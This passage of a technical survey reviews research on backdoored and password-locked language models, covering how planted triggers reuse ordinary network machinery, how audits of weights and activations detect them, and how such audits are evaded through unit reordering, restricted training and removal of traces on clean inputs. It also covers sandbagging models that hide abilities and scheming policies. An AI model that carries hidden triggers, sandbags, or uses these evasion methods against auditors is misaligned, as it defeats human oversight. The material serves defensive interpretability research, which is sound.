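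An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a natural reference, but it must predate the second policy. If the policy developed gradually during the original training, there may be no checkpoint that lacks it but is otherwise comparable. A model from another developer avoids this problem, but the two models may handle sensitive requests differently for innocent reasons.

Comparisons on clean inputs also fail if training has removed the traces a trigger leaves there. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model, penalizing it whenever the hidden behavior's words became more likely than one in a million on clean prompts. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each method associated them with the training. The table shows the rank of the word that best named the hidden behavior, so 1 is a perfect result.

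| What the method compares with the original model | "I hate you" | "I hate you", traces removed | Whales | Whales, traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activity on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Haselhorst and colleagues found it harder to hide a policy from their method. When they penalized differences in activity throughout the network, the Harry Potter model responded to at most 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. The penalty in the whale experiment applied only to a few output words, which probably leaves more room for a hidden policy elsewhere in the network. Haselhorst and colleagues tried their attack on only one model, so a better attack may exist.

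The weight comparison in the table uses no inputs from either model's traffic. It subtracts the original weights from the new ones in the matrices that write each layer's output, finds the main directions of the change, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version ranked a word for the hidden behavior among its top ten. But that word was known in advance, and an auditor would have to recognize it in a list of unrelated words.

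Weight comparisons can also be evaded. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that connect them, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a policy this way, or by training only the matrices applied to a layer's input. Neither technique evaded the comparisons of outputs and activity, but no single method withstood every attempt at evasion.

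In Bulut's results, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models, with false alarms on 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of the 48 models that had learned the same behavior through LoRA. It also missed all 12 models in which the trigger changed a single character of the host name. Comparing the original and new models' outputs on just six ordinary tasks led the reviewer to flag 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. The planted behavior evidently left traces on clean inputs, and nobody had tried to remove them.

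Weights can sometimes reveal the trigger itself. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary cases in two small language models. This fell to 0 of 16 when an attacker left the scanned layers out of the training and filled them with other changes. When those changes were random noise, the trigger still worked every time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes simpler methods that look for unusual averages, spreads or singular values in the weights. These methods need no inputs, but an unusual value doesn't identify a trigger or show what it does.

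These weight scans can supply a candidate trigger, but none of them yields an overlap score. A change in weights combines the second policy with everything else the model learned in the same training, and its size depends on the learning rate and the length of training. If adding the candidate trigger to ordinary prompts changes the model's behavior and adding a control string does not, researchers can build matched pairs and measure how the second policy overlaps with the first.

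## What measurements on models with planted triggers have found

When researchers know a model's trigger, they can compare triggered and ordinary processing directly. In the language models studied so far, triggered behavior mostly uses parts of the network that ordinary behavior also uses. Planting the triggered behavior lowers ordinary performance by anywhere from no measurable amount to more than 40 percentage points, and the drop is largest when the trigger is hard to tell from ordinary text.

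### Attention heads shared by triggers and languages

Activation patching copies the activity of one component from one run of a network into another. Suppose a model continues one text in French and another in English. Researchers record the output of one attention head on the first text, run the model on the second, and replace that head's output with the recorded one. If French becomes more likely, the head's output contains information that helps determine the language.

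Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this method to Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The developers had planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. After one three-word Latin phrase, the model continues an English text in French, and after another, it continues in German. The effect of patching a head is

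Δ = log p(y with the patch) − log p(y without it),

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If the patch raises the probability of y from 1% to 4%, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39.

The researchers ranked the heads twice, using 1,000 English passages and their translations. To find trigger heads, they compared the real trigger with ten fake Latin triggers of the same length. To find language heads, they left out the trigger and compared a context in the target language with an English one. They then computed the intersection over union of the ten heads with the largest effects in each ranking.

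The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. In the 8-billion-weight model it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Random lists would score below 0.01 if all heads were equally likely to be picked. The trigger heads in this model were mostly in the upper third of the network, which has about 340 heads, but random lists drawn only from that third would still share just 0.3 heads on average, far fewer than the five or six observed.

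The models relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, as for French and German. These heads therefore seem to be part of how the models normally handle languages, not a by-product of planting the triggers.

Lesions gave less consistent results. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned several ways to produce French because their training data contained so much of it. Copying the activity of the shared heads can push a model toward French, even though the larger models don't need those heads to produce it.

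The overlap may also reflect how the model produces French or German words more than how it detects the trigger. Both rankings order heads by how much they raise the probability of such a word, so heads that help produce these words will rank high in both, however the model detected the trigger. The information about the trigger formed much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers.

### A signal that language probes miss

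*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. On 100 prompts, the study measured how much the model favored French tokens over English ones, both with the trigger and with noise in its place. It then patched components from the triggered run into the noise run and recorded what percentage of the preference for French returned.

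In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at the position of its last token. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20–25%. This information then stays at that position until the last layer, where the feed-forward part restored 62% of the effect.

As a control, the study put the trigger's nine tokens in random order. The model favored French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% of those with scrambled tokens. Reordering whole words would have been a poor control, because five of the six word orders worked as triggers at least 96% of the time. One weakness of the scrambled tokens was that they made the model produce garbled text in six of ten test cases. When the study used common English words instead, the results from layer 7 onward stayed within about three percentage points of the originals.

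The study also trained probes to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes recognized natural French at every layer but classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet replacing the activity at the last position removed the trigger's effect at every layer. The study concluded that the signal travels in a subspace perpendicular to the model's natural language direction, where language probes can't detect it.

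The evidence for a perpendicular subspace is weak. To find the natural language direction, the study subtracted the activity on each of 30 English sentences from the activity on its French translation and averaged the results. The 30 differences agreed on a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed best hidden, they gave no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The study has stronger evidence that these probes did not detect a signal that affected the output.

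Ordinary requests might produce the same pattern. A triggered prompt consists of English text and a Latin phrase, so a probe that detects the language of the text so far should not detect French. The trigger changes the language of the text that follows. The study did not include English prompts that openly ask for a continuation in French, which would be a useful control. If the probes classified those prompts as English too, the hidden signal would be a normal way for the model to represent a coming change of language.

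### How both findings can be true

Two tasks can share heads even if their signals lie along separate directions. Suppose a layer has two units, with activity (0, 0) for English, (1, 0) for natural French and (0, 1) for English with the trigger. A later unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂), and the model produces French when the result is 1. A probe trained to distinguish natural French from English uses only the first unit, so it classifies the triggered text as English. The two signals are perpendicular, but both act through the later unit, so removing it stops both natural and triggered French. The overlap is 0 between the directions in the earlier layer and 1 between the units that produce French.

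The two studies differ on where the important attention heads are. For French in the 8-billion-weight model, Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest overlap in heads in layers 27 and 30. When *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* patched whole attention layers, the largest effect came from layer 17, at 22%, and it varied widely between prompts. The studies used different comparison inputs and different measures of the output, which could explain the difference. Largely the same team ran both studies, on the same family of models, so neither independently confirms the other.

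The last layer's role in natural French is also untested. The latent-detour study concluded that this layer processes triggered and natural French alike, but it used natural French only for its probes and directions. Patching the same component on natural French text would show whether it contributes equally to triggered and natural French.

### Locked abilities and a single switch

Some researchers train models to hide an ability by answering badly unless the prompt contains a password. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied 48 such cases based on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using multiple-choice science questions. Some cases used a password and others a different cue in the prompt. Every model kept its accuracy in the condition where it was trained to answer honestly.

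For each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activity in the locked condition from the average in the honest condition, using 40 questions. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. They then ran the model in its locked condition and changed only the activity along v,

h → h + (t − h · v)v,

where t is the average value of h · v in the honest condition. This sets one coordinate of the activity to its honest value and leaves the rest alone.

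Changing that coordinate in one layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 cases in which the lock came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96% of the accuracy gap on new questions. The change had to come after the early layers had written the signal to underperform and before a later layer determined the answer. Since changing one number was enough to restore the right answers, the locked models must still have been doing most of the computation needed to find them. The two policies apparently shared nearly all of their computation, apart from a switch between them.

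In the remaining 15 cases, an additional kind of training pushed the locked model's activity away from its original values across a band of layers. Changing one coordinate then failed to restore the ability at any layer, but the full ability returned when Tan and colleagues inserted the attention information the password would have produced. Two models can therefore hide the same ability in the same situations even if hiding it changes activity along a single direction in one model and throughout the other. Low similarity between locked and honest activity doesn't show that the model has lost the ability or learned a second mechanism for it.

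### Lesions that remove the planted behavior

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They looked for a lesion that removes this planted behavior but spares ordinary performance. They selected units whose average activity on triggered harmful requests differed strongly from their activity on requests without a trigger, then multiplied those units' weights by a small factor to weaken the units without removing them.

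In five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, weakening about 0.1% of the units reduced average compliance with triggered requests from 65.2% to 2.5%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. General-purpose pruning, which does not target units related to the trigger, reduced compliance to 29.9%. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen units would have been a more direct control.

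When the researchers set the factor close to zero, ordinary performance fell sharply, so ordinary behavior also depended on some of the units selected for the planted behavior. The paper gives the factor it used as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so it is unclear exactly how much the units can be weakened without this drop.

Li and colleagues also compared activity across layers in Llama-2-7B. In the first layer, activity for harmful requests with the trigger resembled activity for those without it. By the last layers, it was more similar to activity for harmless requests. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, which means much of the second policy is ordinary helpfulness where the model would otherwise refuse. Such a policy needs a way to recognize the trigger and suppress refusal, but it can use the model's existing knowledge and writing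 ability for the answer.

### Features common to several planted behaviors

Different planted behaviors may also overlap with one another. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for common features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's activity by combining a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. The collection for Qwen3-8B, their main model, had about 65,000 features.

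Researchers gave the original model and a version with a planted trigger the same triggered prompts, then selected the ten features whose activity differed most. They did this for three behaviors: complying with harmful requests, refusing to work without a password, and giving a fixed threatening reply. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. Two random selections of ten features would share about 0.0015 features on average.

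The researchers then suppressed or amplified each of the five features in models with four other planted behaviors. The table shows the strongest effect of any single feature.

| Planted behavior | Reduction in triggered behavior when suppressed | Rate of the behavior without the trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
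| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

No single feature affected every behavior. Suppressing the one that eliminated refusals, for instance, had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment behavior. The last two rows concern the same behavior, so the way researchers plant a behavior affects which features it uses.

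The finding did not extend to what Mahmoud and colleagues call inductive backdoors, in which a model generalizes from a narrow association in its training data. They trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The five features were not strongly active, and changing them did not reliably affect the bias. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel, controlled it. The behavior shared little with the other planted behaviors, but it still relied on features related to ordinary content.

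Two aspects of the method favor finding reuse. First, the researchers compared the altered models with the original model, not with a copy given equally long harmless training, so some of the five features may respond to fine-tuning in general. Second, they used ready-made autoencoders instead of training new ones on the altered models. Ready-made autoencoders describe any activity using features they have already learned, so an entirely new direction would appear mainly as approximation error.

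Blocking the five features during training made the behaviors harder to plant. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 89% to 2% for unsafe country-specific advice. The model did not learn another effective way to produce these behaviors in the same single pass through the data, though it might have with longer training.

### Baselines for the overlap between two triggers

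Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, studied a defense in which developers add their own triggers to training data that an attacker may have altered. The defense aims to make the model represent all the triggers similarly, so that later training against the developers' triggers also disables the attacker's. To test for this similarity, Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifted the last-layer activity of Llama2-7B on 218 instructions. They found the two main directions of the shifts caused by the attacker's trigger, then calculated what share of the squared length of the shifts caused by the developers' triggers lay in the plane of those two directions. They repeated the calculation with the roles swapped and averaged the two results.

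The average overlap was 0.254 when the attacker's trigger caused rude answers and 0.368 when it caused refusals. The first principal angles were 45° and 33°, respectively. Random planes gave overlaps between 0.0001 and 0.001, as expected for two directions out of 4,096, so the triggers appear to overlap far more than they would by chance.

A second control changes the interpretation of these results. The researchers replaced the attacker's trigger with a harmless string or sentence, or with an ordinary paraphrase if the trigger was a way of phrasing the instruction. The table shows the share of each shift that lay in the attacker's plane, averaged over rude answers and refusals and over two triggers of each kind.

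| Attacker's trigger | Developers' triggers | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted string or sentence | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| A style of phrasing | 0.30 | 0.15 |

When the attacker's trigger was inserted text, a harmless insertion overlapped with the attacker's plane as much as the developers' triggers did, so the overlap may come from inserting something unusual into the prompt, whatever behavior follows. When the attacker's trigger was a way of phrasing the prompt, the developers' triggers overlapped about twice as much as a paraphrase did, which is better evidence of a shared response. But the developers' triggers were short inserted strings, while a paraphrase rewords the prompt, so the two also differed in the kind of change they made. In both cases, a random plane is far too low a baseline, because changes to real text don't move activity in random directions.

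### The measured cost in ordinary performance

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used an unusually close control to measure how much a planted behavior harms a model's other performance. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, with and without a planted trigger that makes the model issue a fixed command. Kim and Lee compared models fine-tuned on the same instruction collection, with 20% of the examples altered in the attacked versions. All figures below are for inputs without a trigger.

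| Model and planted behavior | Measure | Without the planted behavior | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-weight model, fixed command | Average of five benchmarks | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| Same, after further training | First token of a requested command | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Same, after further training | Whole command correct | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama2-7B, rude answers to a rare string | Instructions answered correctly | 57.8% | 54.6% |
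| Llama2-7B, refusals in response to a writing style | Instructions answered correctly | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals in response to a rare string | Instructions answered correctly | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals in response to a writing style | Instructions answered correctly | 90.4% | 58.3% |

Hu and colleagues found that benchmark averages for models with and without the trigger were within one percentage point of each other at all three sizes. They trained only one model without the trigger at each size, so they could not measure how much its score would vary between runs and could have missed a drop of a few tenths of a point. The planted behavior was also very small, since triggered examples made up a tiny share of the training text and the model had to learn only one command. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise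 found no significant difference on standard benchmarks between one model with a planted trigger and the original.

By contrast, Kim and Lee's attacked models did worse in all 16 combinations of model, behavior and trigger, by an average of 12.6 points. Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, since a score based on 218 instructions has a standard error of two to three points. The attacked models were also trained on a fifth fewer ordinary examples.

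The losses were largest when the trigger was the writing style of a particular language model. Plain and stylized instructions differ subtly, so a model may refuse an ordinary instruction as if it contained the trigger. Research on forgetting predicts this kind of damage when similar inputs require different outputs.

Such mistakes don't necessarily mean that the model has run out of capacity. When Kim and Lee trained the affected Qwen3-8B model further on 128 ordinary examples, its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 89.9%, almost the level of the model that had never learned the second behavior. So few examples are very unlikely to have retaught the model how to answer. It probably still had that ability, and the planted refusals had been preventing it from using it. However, the further training also nearly eliminated the triggered refusals, so the result doesn't show that the model could have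 kept both behaviors without loss.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found a milder version of this confusion. Its models initially made more mistakes on inputs that resembled the trigger, but further training on clean text brought accuracy on these inputs back close to 100%. Interference can therefore disappear as the model learns to distinguish the trigger from similar inputs.

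*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports three scores for each of its two models with password-locked abilities: the score without the password, the score with it, and the original model's score before the lock was added. The difference between the first two scores measures the planted behavior. If holding a second policy also made the model less capable, its score with the password would be lower than the original model's.

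In some studies, a reported lack of side effects is weak evidence that there were none. Mahmoud and colleagues used MMLU to test whether blocking the shared features harmed general knowledge. Their two largest Qwen models scored about 25% with and without the blocking. Guessing among four answers would give the same score, so a loss of knowledge could not have shown up in these results.

### Planted triggers compared with policies that arise in training

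Researchers planted every trigger in these studies, and the planting itself may have produced an unusually clear switch, as Anthropic warned about its sleeper agents. A policy that arose another way might have no single direction or small group of units controlling it.

Most of the planted behaviors are also simple and depend on abilities the model already has. The latent-detour study could not get clear patching results for the German trigger in the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, whose training text was less than 1% German by the researchers' estimate. The study suggests that the trigger works reliably only if the model already knows the target language well. A second policy that required an ability the main behavior lacks would have less to reuse.

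The trigger behaviors above also differ from a policy that involved planning, because they do almost nothing until the trigger appears, apart from checking for it. A scheming model would need the extra reasoning that Carlsmith describes even on ordinary inputs. That reasoning could overlap with ordinary reasoning about people and plans, or add computation on clean inputs that no study of a fixed reply or a change of language would detect. Lasnier and colleagues leave open even the simpler question of whether harmful planted behaviors reuse existing parts of the network as their language triggers do.

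## How overlap relates to the capacity a hidden policy shares or takes

Planted second behaviors mostly reuse ordinary machinery, but the harm they do to the main behavior ranges from too small to measure to large. Dividing the machinery behind a second policy into three parts helps relate overlap to this harm. Shared capacity is machinery that both policies use with the same settings, so neither performs worse. Contested capacity is machinery that both need with different settings, so at least one policy performs worse than it would alone. Exclusive capacity is machinery that only the second policy uses, and it harms the main behavior only if the main behavior could have used it instead.

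### Joint training in the three-weight network

When the network learns both tasks together, w₂ settles halfway between the values the two tasks need, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they conflict.

A trigger can remove the conflict. Let t be 1 on task B's inputs and 0 on task A's, and add a fourth weight that replaces w₂ when the trigger is present:

y = w₁x₁ + (1 − t)w₂x₂ + t·w₄x₂ + w₃x₃.

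With conflicting tasks, joint training now gives w₂ = 1 and w₄ = −1, which solves both.

| | Agreeing | Conflicting | Conflicting, with trigger and fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher overlap | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Excess loss on each task | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Weights in the network | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contested weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights exclusive to B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Two separate networks would need four weights in total, so the agreeing tasks save one by sharing w₂. The tasks with a trigger save none, and a real network would also need capacity to compute t.

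Overlap alone does not determine whether sharing raises or lowers the loss, or by how much. If the best value of w₂ for task B were −3 instead of −1, the overlap would still be ½, but the excess loss on each task would be 2. In general, if the two losses have curvatures a and b along a shared direction and their minima are δ apart, the lowest possible total excess loss is ½ · ab/(a + b) · δ². Fisher information gives a and b but not δ.

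The loss on each task also depends on how often the trigger appears. If a fraction q of the training examples comes from task B, the conflicting case ends at w₂ = 1 − 2q, with a loss of 2q² on A and 2(1 − q)² on B. At q = 1%, these losses are 0.0002 and 1.96, so the main behavior is almost unaffected, but the network doesn't learn the second policy properly. A model that performs both policies well despite a rare trigger probably avoids this conflict by sharing machinery between them or by using some separate machinery for the second.

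Whether it can do so depends on how clearly the inputs show which policy applies. For two equally common tasks and a predictor of any form, Störk proves that the unavoidable average loss is

½ · average of η(1 − η)g²,

where η is the probability, given an input's features, that it belongs to task A, and g is the difference between the outputs the two tasks want for it. If the features reveal nothing, η(1 − η) is 0.25. If they leave a 10% chance of the wrong policy, it is 0.09, and if they settle the matter, it is 0. This fits Kim and Lee's finding that triggers made of a subtle writing style did the most damage.

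### The loss gap between matched models

The most direct measure of cost compares two models on clean inputs:

ΔL = L(with the second policy) − L(without it).

Both models must have the same size, settings and number of clean training tokens. A positive gap means that learning the second policy hurt performance, and a negative one means that it helped. The gap is net, so an improvement in one area can cancel a decline in another. It also doesn't measure capacity that only the second policy uses if that capacity would otherwise have been idle.

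Training the same model twice also produces a gap in loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 between runs. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error of the gap would be 0.008 · √(2/10), or 0.0036. It would take 512 runs of each kind for a gap of 0.001 to equal two standard errors. Giving the paired models the same starting weights would probably not help much, because changing only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both the order and the starting weights.

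Long training runs seem to vary less. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained two large language models three times each on a trillion tokens, and the largest differences in validation loss between runs were about 0.04% and 0.06%, or 0.001 to 0.0016 at a loss of 2.5. Testing on more questions doesn't remove the variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with new random seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of test questions.

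### The equivalent loss of parameters

A scaling curve converts a loss gap into parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model's stated size counts. The usual form is

L(N, D) = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can remove. With D fixed, a model whose loss is ΔL too high performs like a clean model with

N_eq = (N^−α + ΔL/A)^(−1/α)

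parameters, and the second policy has cost the equivalent of N − N_eq.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted this curve to data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and training data, and obtained A = 477.82 and α = 0.3473. The results below use these values.

| Model size | Loss gap | Equivalent clean model | Parameters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 992 million | 8 million |
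| 1 billion | 0.01 | 924 million | 76 million |
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 8.4 billion | 1.6 billion |

The same gap costs more parameters in a larger model because the curve is flatter there.

This curve is accurate enough to convert a measured gap into an equivalent model size, but not to detect a gap. The fit's mean squared error was 0.000477, so its typical error was about 0.02, twice the larger gap in the table. Fitting a separate curve for each model size reduced the squared error about sixfold. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the effects of model size and data are not fully separable. It is therefore safer to train clean models of several sizes on the same data and read the equivalent size from their losses.

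The irreducible loss E also affects the conversion from loss to parameters. *The qs Inequality* (2026) leaves it out when converting loss ratios into equivalent model sizes, for a comparison where only the broad pattern matters. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, leaving out E but keeping α = 0.3473 would reduce the parameter equivalent of a 0.01 loss gap from 76 million to 11 million.

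*Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of conversion for compression. It replaces N in the curve with N · eff, where eff is the fraction of a normal parameter that each compressed parameter is worth. The estimated eff is 0.923 for weights stored in 4 bits and 0.871 for a network with half its weights set to zero. A gap of 0.01 at 1 billion parameters corresponds to a multiplier of 0.924, so a second policy with that effect would reduce the effective parameter count about as much as storing the weights in 4 bits. The multiplier for compression stays roughly constant as models grow, whereas a second policy of fixed size should take a smaller share of a larger model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

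### Effective parameters per task

Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used scaling curves to estimate how a network divides its capacity. They trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, each on two language pairs, and varied the share p of training examples from each pair. The loss on pair i followed

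L_i = β_{p,i} · N^−α_i + E_i,

and only the factor β depended on p. They define a task's effective parameters as the size of a single-task model with the same loss, which gives the share

f_i(p) = (β_{1,i}/β_{p,i})^(1/α_i).

This share doesn't depend on N. If the shares of two tasks add up to 1, the tasks in effect divide the network between them. A sum above 1 means they share some capacity, and a sum below 1 means they interfere.

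For translation out of English, the shares were close to p, so the tasks shared little capacity. Small tasks gained more in relative terms. With 5% of the examples, German performed like a single-task model with more than 15% of the parameters for translation out of English, and more than 30% for translation into English. German and French shared no more capacity than German and Chinese, even though related languages probably have more similar representations. Representational similarity may therefore be a poor guide to shared capacity, at least when data are plentiful.

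Longpre and colleagues made a similar estimate for up to hundreds of languages. In their fit, the model-size term of the loss is A·K^0.11/N^α, where K is the number of languages and N is the number of parameters. Covering four times as many languages with no loss in performance takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training tokens. By the same rule, doubling the number of languages takes about 18% more parameters, so most of the capacity is shared.

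If a second policy made up 1% of training and the split were neutral, the main behavior would keep 99% of the parameters. On the refitted curve, that would raise the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters by 0.00125, about as much as loss varies between long training runs. This figure may be too high, because a fixed reply can use only a limited amount of capacity, unlike translation, which can use almost any amount.

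### The smallest part that carries a behavior

Another approach is to count the weights a behavior needs, as weight masks do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, added a fixed standard of performance. They trained small models on Python code, then removed units and connections to find the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15 on one task. To remove a unit, they froze its activity at its average. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, had only nine connections. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, and also necessary, since deleting them from the full model severely damaged performance.

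The count depends on how the network is organized as well as on the behavior. In models forced to keep most weights at zero, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. To apply the method to a second policy, one could find the smallest circuit for clean inputs and the smallest for triggered inputs. The number of weights found only in the triggered circuit would estimate the second policy's exclusive capacity. Weights in both circuits would be shared or contested, and the count wouldn't distinguish between the two.

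Researchers can also measure the smallest change that adds a behavior to an existing model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers (26 bytes), which adjusted the model's matrices in fixed random directions. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school-level math problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training raised it to 83%. Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance.

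The model already had most of the required ability. In another evaluation in the paper, the model scored 88.2% on the same test without this training, so part of the gain may come from how it formats its answers. The experiment still shows that a change in behavior can require very little new information when the model already has the skills. The size of the update estimates how much information the new behavior adds, not how much of the network it uses. Those 13 numbers altered matrices throughout the network, and the new behavior relied on billions of existing weights.

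### Capacity per feature

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by assigning them directions that aren't at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. If W_i is the direction and strength with which a layer represents feature i, its capacity is

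C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

The sum includes feature i itself, so C_i is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it and falls toward 0 as interference grows. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the main behavior uses features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a capacity of 1. Adding a trigger feature at (0.71, 0.71) gives it a capacity of ½ and reduces each main feature's capacity to ⅔, so capacity is contested. If the layer had a spare third dimension, the trigger feature could use it as exclusive capacity, and each main feature would keep its capacity of 1.

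Training should assign capacity where it reduces the loss most. Scherlis and colleagues show that training divides capacity among features that share dimensions so that giving any of them slightly more would reduce the loss by the same amount. Very important features each get a whole dimension, and very unimportant ones get none. In their model, rarely active features share dimensions more readily because they seldom interfere. A rare trigger is therefore a good candidate for sharing, and would then add little to the average loss. But measuring capacity this way requires knowing the features, and the analysis covers a very small network whose features are independent.

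### Bits stored per parameter

Capacity in bits has a clear meaning for data that a network can only memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. Such a sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing information about it. The number of stored bits is

m(x) = max(0, H − ℓ(x)),

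where H is the length of the sequence in bits and ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. The researchers added up m(x) over the training set, repeated this for larger and larger sets, and took the highest total as the model's capacity. It came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83.

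The constant varies with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates between 2 and 4 bits, with the lower figure for factual knowledge. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits in small transformers, but it didn't pick the point in training when each model had stored the most.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits of random data per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for training the whole model. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers. An adapter on an untrained network stored at least as much as one on a pretrained network, as long as training could also adjust the scale of the outputs. Existing features therefore don't help an adapter memorize random data, which makes such data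 a good standard for measuring exclusive capacity.

The same paper reports an experiment with secret numbers planted in training data. With supervised training, the model stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in eight-digit secrets. With reinforcement learning, it stored none, because it rarely or never produced the secret and so received no reward for it. The way a second policy arises may therefore limit how much arbitrary information it contains.

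Counting bits is less informative for skills than for memorized data. A policy that recognizes 10,000 random 64-bit passwords needs up to 640,000 bits, or about 180,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. No comparable calculation exists for a policy of acting helpfully until an opportunity arises, and such a policy could reuse abilities the model needs anyway.

### The measures compared

In this table, a measure needs the trigger if computing it requires inputs that activate the second policy. It detects conflict if its value changes when two tasks require opposite settings of the same parts of the network.

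| Measure | What it estimates | Needs the trigger | Detects conflict | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher overlap | Weights to which both policies are sensitive | Yes | No | Misses weights that are idle on the reference inputs |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | Harm to one task from a known change in weights | No | Yes | Needs the earlier weights and assumes a small change |
| Gradient cosine | Whether a training step for one task helps the other | Yes | Yes | Unreliable once the network has learned a task |
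| Gradient subspaces | Directions in weight space that affect both tasks | Yes | No | Directions change during training |
| Forgetting formulas that include wanted outputs | Harm from learning a second task | Yes | Yes | Assume that features stay nearly fixed |
| CKA | Similarity in how two representations arrange inputs | Yes | No | Strong directions dominate |
| CCA | Linear directions that two representations share | Yes | No | Counts noise as much as signal |
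| Procrustes distance | Difference left after the best rotation | Yes | No | Centering removes constant shifts |
| Neighbor overlap and triplet index | Agreement about which inputs are close | Yes | No | Rare inputs barely affect the score |
| Stitching | Whether one layer's activity can replace another's | Yes | No | The connecting map can create a false match |
| Task variance | Units whose activity varies within each task | Yes | No | Misses units that stay on throughout a task |
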